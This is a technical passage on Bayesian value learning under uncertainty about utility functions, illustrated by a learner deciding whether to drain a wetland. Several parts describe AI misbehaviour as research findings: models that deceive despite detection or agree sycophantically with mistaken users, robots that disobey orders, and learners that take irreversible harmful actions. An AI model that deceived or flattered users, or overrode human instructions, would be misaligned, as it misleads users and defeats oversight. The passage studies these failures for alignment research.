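- If $d$ is the result of doing nothing, the learner waits, and would do so for any $p$ above zero.

Deciding by coin toss whether to accept an irreversible loss is an odd compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a similar objection using the example of a donor who wants to split a budget between poverty and animal welfare. Their rule counts a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole budget as equal to a split, and they doubt that people who like to split would agree.

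Bargaining's answer also changes if the agent considers several decisions together. In another of the paper's examples, Jenny is equally unsure between two moral theories. One puts great weight on where she donates and little on whether she kills one person to save two, and the other does the reverse. If she makes the two choices separately, under bargaining she tosses a coin for each. If she makes them together, she follows each theory on the choice it weights more heavily, which is nearly the best result under both. This is a reason to bargain over many decisions at once, but a learner can't put all its future decisions into one bundle. The paper tentatively concludes that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximizing an average.

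Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) explores a version of bargaining that gives each theory's representative a share of the agent's resources proportional to the theory's probability. A 5 percent share might be enough to save the wetland, because delaying the draining by one period lowers $U_1$ by only 1.

Voting needs even less information than bargaining. If the learner follows the most probable candidate, it drains at once for any $p$ below one half, however bad draining is under the other candidate. Pairwise majority votes can also produce a cycle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an example with three theories, held with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, in which option B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. A learner offered these options two at a time could end up with any of them, depending on the order.

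### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

All these methods are meant to stop a candidate from dominating the choice just because its numbers are large. Armstrong's example is "exponential utilitarianism", which multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population. When one of the options is a world of ten thousand people, this theory determines the choice at almost any credence above zero.

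In the wetland example, suppose the learner also assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to $U_3$, under which draining is worth a trillion. Waiting one period would lose a tenth of that value if $U_3$ were true, so $U_3$ adds 100 to the expected loss from waiting. At $p = 0.05$, waiting was better than draining by only 4.05, so the learner now drains. If draining were instead worth minus a trillion under $U_3$, the learner would wait even at $p = 0$. With infinitely many candidates, the stakes can grow faster than the probabilities shrink, and the average may not exist. This is a known problem for simplicity-based priors.

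One objection is that some theories really involve higher stakes, and that fairness is owed to people, not to theories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take this objection seriously, and disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say has any bearing on how they actually compare. For the wetland, the objection seems right if the designers had good grounds for the 10 and the 100, because normalizing would then discard the information that made the learner wait.

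Bounding the utilities is a less drastic solution. If every value lies between −100 and 100, a candidate with probability $\varepsilon$ can change the comparison between two options by at most $200\varepsilon$. Overturning the decision to wait at $p = 0.05$ would take a probability of about 2 percent, so a one-in-a-billion candidate could not do it. But the bound has to be in common units, since a function that never exceeds a trillion is also bounded. Stretching every candidate to fill the same interval is just range normalization, while cutting off values at a common limit makes a loss of 10,000 count the same as a loss of 100.

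Designers sometimes want one consideration to dominate. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) puts infinitely more weight on a shutdown instruction than on the task, so that no gain on the task can justify evading the instruction. This makes sense when the agent knows it has received the instruction. But if an uncertain candidate utility function had infinite weight, it would determine the agent's choice whenever it ranked one option above the others, at any probability above zero.

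### Eckersley's impossibility argument

Peter Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that better units can't solve the underlying problem. He starts from theorems in population ethics showing that no complete ranking of possible populations satisfies a small set of strong moral intuitions. The proofs construct a cycle in which the intuitions require each population to be better than the next and the last to be better than the first. An average of utility functions is itself a utility function, so it must violate at least one of the intuitions however the functions are scaled. Eckersley adds that learning the function from people doesn't help, because the problem persists at every stage of training.

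He also doubts that a fixed exchange rate between total and average wellbeing makes sense. A rate that seems reasonable for today's population could make average wellbeing almost irrelevant once technology allows a much larger population.

His remedy is to build uncertainty into the objective, either by leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked or by using a probability distribution over complete rankings. In the first case, at least two comparisons in the cycle must stay open, because if only one were open, transitivity would settle it. In the second, every ranking violates at least one of the intuitions that form the cycle, so the probabilities of violating each intuition add up to at least 1. In a cycle of three, at least one intuition therefore has at least a one-in-three chance of being violated.

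A value learner already has a distribution over rankings, but Dewey's rule turns it into a single utility function whenever the learner acts. Eckersley suggests rules that avoid this step, such as taking the action most likely to be best if it leads by a set margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. Such a rule requires no common units, but it ignores the size of the loss. At $p = 0.05$, draining at once has a 95 percent chance of being the best action, so with a required lead of 80 percentage points the learner would drain without asking for supervision.

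Leaving options unranked unless all candidates agree has the opposite effect. The learner can't rank draining against waiting at any $p$ above zero, even one in a billion. Eckersley's suggestions for such an agent include doing nothing, asking for help and choosing at random, but he admits that none is ideal.

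## Finite lists of utility functions written by designers

The simplest way to build a prior is to write down some candidate utility functions and divide the probability among them, as in the wetland example. Anyone can read such a list and work out beforehand what the learner will do. The calculations take little computation, and learning is fast if the true utility function is on the list. With ten equally probable candidates, if each observation favors the true one 3 to 1 over each of the others, five observations are enough for 95 percent confidence.

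Designers can list features instead of complete functions. A feature is a measurable quantity, such as the area of farmland, and each candidate is a weighted sum of features, $U = w_1 f_1 + \dots + w_n f_n$. The prior covers every combination of weights, so there are infinitely many candidates, but none can value anything the designers left out of the features.

### When the true candidate is missing

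Suppose the designers strike $U_2$ from the wetland list, so that $U_1$ has probability 1. Draining at once is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9, so the learner drains. It is certain that draining is right and that it has nothing left to learn, so it calculates a quasi-option value of zero. If $U_2$ is true, the loss is 100. No evidence could have prevented this loss, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero.

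A longer list doesn't help if the true utility function is still missing. Suppose the designers add $U_F$, which assigns value to farmland and flood protection. No town lies downstream of this wetland, so draining it is worth 8 under $U_F$. If the learner gives $U_1$ and $U_F$ equal probability, draining has an expected value of 9 and waiting has 8.1. The learner drains the wetland without looking at any evidence, because draining is the best action under both candidates.

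Suppose a regulation forces the learner to first watch people decide whether to protect twenty other marshes. People care about wildlife, as $U_2$ implies, and they protect 15 of the 20. The probability of protecting each marsh was 25 percent under $U_1$ and 60 percent under $U_F$, so the odds of $U_F$ over $U_1$ rise from even to about 22,000 to 1. The learner correctly infers that people like marshes, but it attributes this to flood protection and drains the wetland, more confident in that explanation than before.

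Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied this situation in general. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set of hypotheses that depends on the model, on which hypotheses the prior allows, and on where the data really come from. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a modern version, in which the posterior concentrates near the allowed hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. For a candidate $U$ and possible observations $e$, this divergence is

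$$D(U) = \sum_e P(e)\,\ln\frac{P(e)}{P(e \mid U)}$$

where $P(e)$ is the true probability of $e$. It measures how badly the candidate predicts the evidence on average. If people protect 75 percent of marshes, the divergence is 0.05 for $U_F$ and 0.55 for $U_1$, so $U_F$ wins. The formula contains no term for how much harm a candidate would do if the learner acted on it.

Berk also gave an example in which the posterior never settles. Something similar can happen in the wetland case, even with $U_2$ back on the list. Suppose $U_1$ predicts that people will protect 25 percent of marshes and $U_2$ predicts 75 percent, but people actually protect half of them, for reasons that neither candidate captures. Each choice is equally likely to multiply the odds by 3 in favor of $U_1$ or in favor of $U_2$, so the posterior keeps moving back and forth. Eventually, decisions to clear a marsh will outnumber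 decisions to protect one by five. A learner that started from even odds will then consider $U_1$ 243 times as likely as $U_2$. That exceeds the threshold of a hundred to one, so the learner will drain the wetland by then at the latest, and it can't undo this when later choices move the odds back. The chance that clearing decisions will take a lead of five within a hundred choices is about 62 percent.

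A learner's actions can also affect which evidence it sees. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) extended Berk's result to this case in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* and found that beliefs settle on whichever allowed model best fits the evidence generated by past actions. The best-fitting wrong model can therefore depend on the learner's early actions.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them. Suppose users approve of 70 percent of agreeing answers and 80 percent of honest ones. The system's model has only one parameter, $\theta$, with agreement winning approval with probability $\theta$ and honesty with probability $1-\theta$, so it can't represent users who usually approve of both. If the system always agrees, it gets 70 percent approval, which under its model implies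 that honesty would get only 30 percent, so it keeps agreeing. If it had started out honest, its 80 percent approval would have implied only 20 percent for agreement, and it would have stayed honest. When Xu and colleagues tested a version of this on six families of language models, the models often got stuck on agreeing in settings that usually rewarded both answers.

### Missing features and superfluous ones

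*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares the effects of having too few features and too many in a robot's model of a person's reward. At each step, a simulated person gives the robot an order, usually but not always a good one. The robot uses the orders to estimate the person's reward weights, then takes the action that its estimate favors, which may not be the one ordered. The standard setup has ten actions and ten features. The paper compares this robot with one that always obeys.

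If the robot has the right model of the person, acting on the average of its posterior never does worse in expectation than obeying, and does better when the person makes mistakes. In simulations where the robot's model was missing features, a robot that used the best-fitting weights disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model had unnecessary features, the robot was more obedient than with the correct model and still converged to the best possible result.

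The robot can follow an order only if some set of weights would make the ordered action the best one. Milli and colleagues give an example with two features and three actions, which score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No set of weights makes the middle action better than both of the others, so the robot will always treat an order to choose it as mistaken. It will also treat an order to leave the wetland alone as mistaken when $U_1$ is the only candidate. Ryan Carey's shutdown cases, covered in a later section, involve the same problem with orders to switch off.

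Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features. Their analysis mostly concerns a repeated game in which no action affects later rounds, so a robot that starts badly loses only the reward from the early rounds. The wetland learner, however, cannot undo draining. Suppose its designers, to be safe, give it a long list of equally probable candidates, and every candidate except $U_2$ agrees with $U_1$ about draining. The learner waits only if the list has no more than 100 entries, and otherwise drains at once.

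### Attributes that no candidate mentions

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that optimizes an objective covering only some of the attributes a person cares about. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources. If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could still reduce it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective.

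Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. The system instead gives revenue and engagement about 7.1 each and the others nothing, for a total of about 14. True utility rises at first, then levels off and falls, so a designer who checked only the early results would think the objective was working. The pattern is the same with a different pair of attributes in the objective.

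Under two stronger assumptions, the loss has no limit. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either physically impossible or very bad for the person. The second is that at least one missing attribute can fall low enough. Diminishing returns make the first assumption plausible. The second is less certain, since some things people value can't get much worse than absent.

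These results concern a single fixed objective, but a value learner's uncertainty does not protect against an omission that all its candidate utility functions share. If every candidate omits wildlife, so does their average, whatever the probabilities. Adding one candidate that includes wildlife corrects this if it has enough weight.

### When the range of hypotheses fixes behavior

Even a list that mentions the right harm can cover too narrow a range of sizes for it. Xu and colleagues analyze a related problem with an agent that knows its utility function but not the risks it faces. Honesty earns it 10 points for certain. Deception earns 100 if it succeeds and loses 100 if someone detects it, so deception has the higher expected payoff when the chance of detection is below 45 percent. The true chance is higher than that, but the agent can only hold estimates within a fixed range. If it keeps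 deceiving, its estimate settles on the value in the range that lies closest to the truth. There are three cases:

- **The whole range is below 45 percent.** The agent always deceives. If its highest possible estimate is 10 percent, then even constant detection leaves it believing that deception is worth 80 points.
- **The range extends to both sides of 45 percent.** Honesty can last, but an honest agent gets no evidence about detection. Nothing corrects an optimistic estimate until the agent acts on it, and if it deceives often enough it learns to stop.
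- **The whole range is above 45 percent.** The agent is always honest, and would be even if detection never happened.

The wetland learner has a similar threshold for the size of the harm, 19 at $p = 0.05$. If every version of $U_2$ on the list puts the harm below that, the learner drains the wetland at once, whatever the true harm. If some versions put it above and others below, the decision depends on their relative weights. The deceptive agent can return to honesty after a few detections, but the wetland learner can't undo the draining when it discovers the true harm.

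Xu and colleagues tested the three cases on the same six model families, with true detection rates from 0 to 100 percent. Models in the overconfident condition deceived almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain, while models in the pessimistic condition almost never deceived. Those with a range spanning the threshold deceived less as the detection rate rose, but often didn't stop completely above 45 percent.

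This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experimenters wrote the beliefs into the models' instructions. They told the overconfident models that the risk was under 10 percent and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The results show that models can follow such instructions for fifty steps, but not that a model which had learned its beliefs in training would hold them as firmly.

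Xu and colleagues recommend building agents that can't form beliefs optimistic enough to justify unsafe actions. This works in their game because the designers already know which risk to exaggerate, but it can't protect a wetland whose wildlife the designers never thought of. A learner that can only believe in large harms will also keep putting off useful, harmless projects.

### Remedies, and what they need before the irreversible step

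A catch-all candidate, meaning "none of the above", is the only remedy here that could work from the first step without evidence or human help. But the learner can't use it until the designers give it a prior, a likelihood and a utility for each action. Suppose they add one to a list that otherwise contains only $U_1$. If the catch-all assigns 0 to every action, the learner still drains. If it assigns −100 to draining, it works just as $U_2$ did, and the learner waits only if the catch-all's prior is above the same threshold. The designers therefore have to guess both the probability and the size of a harm they haven't identified.

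The likelihood for the catch-all is also hard to choose. A natural option is to treat all choices as equally likely. In the marsh example, the catch-all would then predict that people protect half the marshes. This is further from the true 75 percent than the 60 percent predicted by $U_F$, so observing the twenty decisions would cut the odds on the catch-all relative to $U_F$ to about a fifth of what they were, even though the catch-all is correct that none of the listed utility functions is the true one.

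Another approach is to test the list before relying on it. Milli and colleagues had their robot obey its first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, the robot checked whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its first. A robot that uses the best-fitting weights and no prior should nearly always pass this check if its features are right. If the robot failed too often, it kept obeying. It did better than a robot without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

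The test comes before any independent action, so it could catch a problem in time to prevent irreversible harm. However, it relies on a property of the best-fitting estimate that a Bayesian learner lacks, and Milli and colleagues don't know of an equally simple test for Bayesian learners. The early orders also have to involve the missing feature, so ten orders about roads and fences would not reveal that the learner has no feature for wildlife.

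Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a test that does use Bayesian inference. Their robot estimates $\beta$, the reliability of human choices, together with the person's objective, instead of assuming a fixed value for it. Suppose someone keeps pushing a robot arm down so that it carries a cup close to the table, and none of the robot's hypotheses includes distance from the table. The pushes look almost random under every hypothesis, so the estimate of $\beta$ is low for all of them. The robot can take this as a sign that its list of hypotheses is missing something. Bobu and colleagues note that earlier methods that track uncertainty about the objective, including inverse reward design, still assume that the true objective is in the robot's hypothesis space.

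They also acknowledge that a wrong hypothesis may explain people's behavior well enough that the robot mistakes a missing feature for slight noise. Richer hypothesis spaces make this more likely, and the only solution is a lot more human input. In the marsh example, the learner needs about six observations on average to become 95 percent sure of $U_F$ over $U_1$. It needs about 43 before the expected gap between what $U_F$ predicts and what people do reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for suspecting that a model is wrong, so it becomes confident long before it has much sign of a problem.

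A low estimate of $\beta$ can make a value learner less careful, because a learner that treats people's choices as noise has less reason to wait for them. For a low estimate to serve as a warning, the learner therefore needs a separate rule that makes it stop and ask for help.

If a test reveals a gap, people can try to fill it. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes a method in which a robot asks a person to teach it the missing feature when its confidence falls below a threshold. The person provides "feature traces", typically sequences of positions that start where the feature is strong and end where it is absent. This suits a feature like distance from a table. Teaching a learner what makes a wetland valuable would be harder, and would have to happen before the learner drained one. The designers would also have to choose a prior for any candidate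 added to the list late, because Bayes' rule doesn't provide one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways of handling an incomplete objective. If the robot can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, any gain on the objective is also a gain for the person, but the robot must then avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. Alternatively, the person can revise the objective at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources, doesn't interfere with the revisions and changes the world slowly enough for the revisions to keep up.

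Their model has no irreversible actions, since a person who notices a neglected attribute can always move resources back to it. Revising the objective would work if the learner drained the wetland a little at a time and the wildlife could recover between revisions. If the learner drains it in a single step, the person has to revise the objective beforehand, when nothing has yet gone wrong to show them what it is missing.

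## Weighting utility functions by simplicity

A learner whose list omits $U_2$ can never discover that $U_2$ is true. A simplicity prior avoids this problem by including every utility function that a computer program can calculate, and giving more weight to those with shorter programs:

$$P(U) \propto 2^{-K(U)}$$

Here $K(U)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $U$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$ in a chosen programming language. Each extra bit halves the weight. If no program is the beginning of another, the terms $2^{-K(U)}$ add up to at most 1, so infinitely many candidates can each have a positive probability. Ray Solomonoff proposed this kind of weighting in 1964 as a general method of prediction, in which the programs are hypotheses about what produces the data.

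The prior is attractive because it gives every computable candidate some probability, and because a candidate's length limits how much evidence is needed to make it probable. A candidate 1,000 bits long starts with a probability of at least $2^{-1000}$. An observation that favors it 3 to 1 over every rival provides about 1.6 bits of evidence, so 634 such observations are enough to raise its probability to 95 percent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar prior over all computable universes, so that an agent's hypotheses include the true one and its predictions converge to the truth. No program can compute $K$ exactly, so a real learner would have to approximate it.

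In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) suggests using Solomonoff's prior for utility functions. He wants to define preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy the preferences of all beings, in a world made only of physics. His model world is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change state according to fixed rules. The model doesn't specify which patterns of cells are agents, so he treats any pattern as evidence about a utility function. The likelihood is the probability that a roughly rational being who wanted to maximize $U$ would have chosen that pattern. This likelihood is high if the pattern is unusually good at raising $U$, and low if most other patterns would do as well, as with a utility function that values entropy. The prior reduces the weight of contrived utility functions that fit the pattern exactly.

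Oesterheld defines a pattern's welfare as the average of all utility functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, the same average as in Dewey's rule. He offers it as a definition for ethics, not a design for a machine, and leaves open how to compare the scales of different utility functions.

### The price of a few bits

Suppose $U_1$ and $U_2$ are again the only candidates, and the shortest program for $U_2$ is $d$ bits longer than the shortest program for $U_1$. The prior odds in favor of $U_1$ are then $2^d$ to 1, and the learner drains the wetland at once if those odds exceed 100 to 1.

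| Extra bits in $U_2$ | Prior odds against $U_2$ | First action | Observations favoring $U_2$ 3 to 1 that would make it wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 to 1 | waits | 0 |
| 7 | 128 to 1 | drains | 1 |
| 20 | about a million to 1 | drains | 9 |
| 1,000 | about $10^{301}$ to 1 | drains | 627 |

Waiting is worth more than draining at six extra bits (8.86 versus 8.31) but less at seven (8.93 versus 9.15). A character of ordinary text takes eight bits. Since $U_2$ values wildlife as well as farmland, its program probably has to define wildlife, which could easily take hundreds of bits.

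A larger harm can compensate for a longer program, but the harm has to double with every extra bit. At 20 extra bits, the learner waits only if draining would lose more than about a million under $U_2$, whereas a needless wait loses only 1. Making the learner more patient helps just as slowly. If the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the learner waits at up to nine extra bits.

The full prior gives somewhat more weight to preserving the wetland than this comparison suggests, because many different programs may oppose draining it. If there are 1,024 of them, all equally long, their combined weight equals that of a single program ten bits shorter. But the programs that favor draining also come in many versions, so the result depends on the difference between the two total weights.

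### Sums that do not converge

With infinitely many hypotheses, the learner's expected utilities may not converge, leaving it with none to compare. Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves this for an agent that knows its utility function but not its environment, and gives some probability to every computable environment that fits its observations. If the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge only if the function is bounded.

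The proof compares how fast probabilities shrink with how fast utilities can grow. De Blanc assumes that the probabilities stay above some positive computable function of a program's position in the list of all programs. The largest output among the first $n$ programs exceeds any given computable function of $n$ infinitely often. He uses this to construct infinitely many environments for which probability times utility is at least 1 in absolute value, so the expected utility sum does not converge.

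In a later paper, de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that act repeatedly and whose utility depends on what they perceive. Observations don't solve the problem, because at every stage there are still infinitely many troublesome environments that fit everything the agent has seen. He lists several ways out:

- The utility function could depend on something other than perceptions, in which case the theorem no longer applies.
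- It could be uncomputable. If the utility of a sequence of perceptions is its Kolmogorov complexity, for example, utility is unbounded but its expected value is finite.
- The agent could consider fewer environments.
- The utility function could be bounded, which de Blanc suggests may be the simplest approach.

A similar problem arises when the uncertainty is about utility functions. The simplicity prior includes $U_2$ multiplied by 10, by a million and by $10^{100}$. Multiplying by $10^{100}$ raises the stakes by a factor of about $2^{332}$, but a program can express that number in far fewer than 332 bits. This multiple therefore counts for more in the average than $U_2$ itself, and larger multiples count for even more. Multiples of $U_1$ affect the average in the same way but in the opposite direction, so the average for draining at the first step has no definite value. Bounding the utility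 functions prevents this only if the bound is in units common to all of them.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealized reinforcement learner with a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable environment. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace its rewards with a utility function on histories, as in Dewey's rule. Some programs in the prior predict a few observations and then produce nothing more, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The agent's probabilities for the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. This leaves another gap in the average, and the designers have to decide what the missing probability means before they can calculate an expected utility.

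The missing probability can represent the chance that the history ends, or that the agent "dies", in which case histories that stop are also assigned utilities. It can also represent ignorance about what happens next. Wyeth and Hutter then consider every probability distribution that assigns the missing probability to some continuation, and use the one with the lowest expected utility. The Choquet integral gives this worst-case value.

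The choice can reverse a decision. In one of their examples, a safe action always earns a reward of 1, while a risky action is equally likely to earn 2 or to stop the environment. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always playing safe is therefore worth 1. If stopping means death, always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If stopping means ignorance, and 1 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation earns 1 at every step. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the supposedly pessimistic method recommends it.

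For the wetland, the effect can be the opposite. Suppose that at $p = 0.005$, where draining was worth 9.45 and waiting 8.955, 1 percent of the learner's forecast for draining comes from programs that stop, and none of its forecast for waiting does. If a history that stops is worth 0, the value of draining falls to about 9.36 and the learner still drains. If the learner instead assumes the worst continuation, worth −100, the value of draining falls to about 8.36 and the learner waits.

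Wyeth and Hutter also show that some utility functions have no optimal policy. If an agent can press a button only once, and pressing it at step $t$ gives a reward of $1 - 1/t$, the agent should press it eventually, but waiting one more step always gives a larger reward. Requiring the utility function to be continuous prevents this, because events far enough in the future can then change the utility only slightly. Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory and acknowledge that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

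### The choice of programming language

$K(U)$ depends on the language. A compiler can translate programs from one language to another, so switching languages changes every $K(U)$ by at most a fixed number of bits. This bound is reassuring for prediction. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that Solomonoff's method eventually succeeds even with a terrible choice of universal machine, the formal counterpart of a language. But the fixed number is roughly the length of a compiler, which is usually much more than seven bits. $U_2$ could therefore be seven bits longer than $U_1$ in one language and seven bits shorter in another, and the learner would drain the wetland at once only if its designers chose the first.

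A bad choice of language can do lasting damage when an agent acts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that such a choice can lock AIXI into almost any behavior. They start with any policy a computer can carry out, such as always doing nothing, and add an environment that matches the agent's ordinary expectations as long as it follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. The "dogmatic prior" puts nearly all its weight on this environment.

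Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the threatening environment has 99 percent of the weight. Departing from the policy is then worth at most 0.01, so the agent conforms whenever it expects more than that from conforming. Its observations don't weaken the threat, because the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions until the agent departs. In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent predicts a sequence of bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. If the policy gets every third bit right, AIXI sticks to it and does worse than random guessing.

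A language with this effect need not look extreme, since with a threat of this strength, programs from the original language need at most seven extra bits to run in the new one. Leike and Hutter suggest excluding such languages as unnatural, but nobody has satisfactorily defined which languages are natural. One proposal is to require short compilers to and from a reference language, but choosing the reference language raises the same problem.

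A prior over utility functions can be dogmatic too. Let $U_D$ be the same as $U_2$, except that it subtracts 1,000 if the learner doesn't drain this wetland at once. Both candidates predict the same human choices about other marshes, so watching those choices never changes the odds between them. With equal weight on the two, draining has an expected utility of −100 and leaving the wetland alone has −500, so the learner drains it even though both candidates value wildlife.

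A value learner has one advantage over AIXI. AIXI can test the threat only by departing from the policy, whereas people can tell a value learner to leave the wetland alone, and it can use its likelihood to count this instruction as evidence against $U_D$. However, they have to tell it before it drains the wetland. A value learner is also easier to trap than AIXI, because a larger penalty can offset a candidate utility function's low weight.

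The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent that eventually performs well, on average over time, whatever the language. This requires it to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, such as draining the only wetland, because the standard compares it only with the best policy still available. A Bayesian agent that looks far enough ahead does learn to act well without extra exploration in ergodic environments, where it can always return to earlier states, but environments with irreversible actions are not ergodic.

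### Behavior that fits opposite values

The learner's likelihood depends on how people turn their values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a simplicity prior could determine both the values and this process. They split a person's policy $\pi$ (what the person does in every situation) into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner, which includes any biases and mistakes, turns the reward function into the policy, so $p(R) = \pi$. They also assume the learner knows $\pi$ perfectly, so more observation can't help.

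Every reward function fits every policy, because some planner ignores the reward function and produces $\pi$ regardless. A simplicity prior might be expected to eliminate such explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that are also simple. Applied to people who protect marshes, they are:

- **An indifferent planner with a reward of zero.** People protect marshes automatically and want nothing.
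- **A greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does.** The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. People protect marshes because all they want is to do exactly what they do.
- **An anti-greedy planner with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does.** People always choose what they like least.

Each pair needs little more than a description of $\pi$. Any other pair that fits also determines $\pi$, so it can't be much simpler.

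They also show that changing the sign of both parts of the true pair $(p, R)$ gives a pair $(-p, -R)$ that produces the same behavior and needs only a slightly longer program. For example, if people protect marshes because they value wildlife and plan well, their behavior also fits the explanation that they hate wildlife and plan perversely.

The flipped version of $U_2$, $-U_2$, assigns +100 to draining the wetland. If $U_2$ and $-U_2$ have equal weight, draining is worth 0 on average. If $U_1$ also has a 1 percent probability, draining is worth 0.1, so the learner drains. If the flipped explanation is one bit longer than the true one, the weights are 2/3 for $U_2$ and 1/3 for $-U_2$, and draining is worth about −33. If it is one bit shorter, draining is worth about +33. The learner cannot correct these weights by observing choices.

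Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. The regret of a policy is how far it falls short of the best policy under the true reward function. If the behavior leaves every reward function possible, then for any policy, the regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. This is because a policy's regrets under $R$ and $-R$ add up to the gap between the best and worst policies under $R$, so one of them is at least half that gap. For example, a learner that drains with probability $q$ has a regret of $100q$ under $U_2$ and $100(1-q)$ under $-U_2$, and one of these is at least 50 for every $q$.

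Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that the degenerate and flipped pairs fit the behavior is complete and holds in any language. Their proof that these pairs are nearly as simple as possible, or as simple as the true pair, assumes a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as changing a sign take only a few bits. They argue that ordinary languages qualify, but acknowledge that one could design a language in which the true pair is a single character and everything else is very long.

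Their remaining claim, that the true pair is substantially more complex than the degenerate ones, is a conjecture. They point out that a full account of human bias would be very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and a true planner would have to reproduce the size of that effect. Judgments about what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and even with the order in which questions are asked. They also note that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success.

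Critics in online discussions of the paper have challenged this conjecture. They argue that the true pair, even if very complex, may be the shortest way to specify human behavior, in which case the degenerate pairs would be no simpler. They add that the argument would also undermine the use of simplicity in physics, where an empty initial universe and a "law" that lists every later event would fit all the data. One answer is that someone who only wants to predict events can use either account, whereas a value learner acts on the reward function alone and needs the right split. The objection also does not address the flipped pair.

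Armstrong and Mindermann considered changing the measure of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect other incorrect pairs to meet this requirement.

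The formula for human choice in the letters example excludes the flipped explanation by assuming that $\beta$ is positive. Its predictions depend on $\beta V_U(c)$, which stays the same if both factors change sign. An owner who prefers "clear" but has a $\beta$ of −2 keeps letters as often as one who prefers "archive" and has a $\beta$ of 2. If the learner assigns equal probability to the two values of $\beta$, its probability for "archive" stays at 0.2 however many letters the owner keeps. Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption like a positive $\beta$ "normative", because it concerns how people's choices relate to what they want, and the choices alone can't establish it.

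## Priors built from models of human choice

Designers can build a prior from what they already know about how people choose and what people tend to want. The learner then has this information before it meets its user, and so before its first irreversible action. A simplicity prior, by contrast, contains no information about people, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems imply that watching people can't supply all of it.

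### Priors over reward functions

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning uses the formula for human choice from the letters example. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) gave their learner a model of the environment, a record of which action an expert took in each state, and a prior over reward functions. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every state. The learner calculates $Q^*(s,a,R)$, the expert's expected total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. It then applies the formula with $Q^*$ as the value of each action, and multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded actions to get the likelihood.

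The choice of prior depends on the problem:

- A uniform prior makes all rewards between a minimum and a maximum equally probable. It suits designers who know nothing about the rewards.
- A Gaussian or Laplacian prior, centered on zero, suits problems in which most states hardly matter.
- A Beta prior has peaks at the low and high ends. It suits planning problems, where a few goal states matter a great deal.
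- An Ising prior, which comes from the physics of magnets, links the rewards of neighboring states. Ramachandran and Amir used it for adventure games, where a locked door no longer matters once the player has the treasure.

In simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian learner recovered rewards and policies much more accurately than an earlier, non-Bayesian method. It used a uniform prior, even though the true rewards came from a Gaussian distribution.

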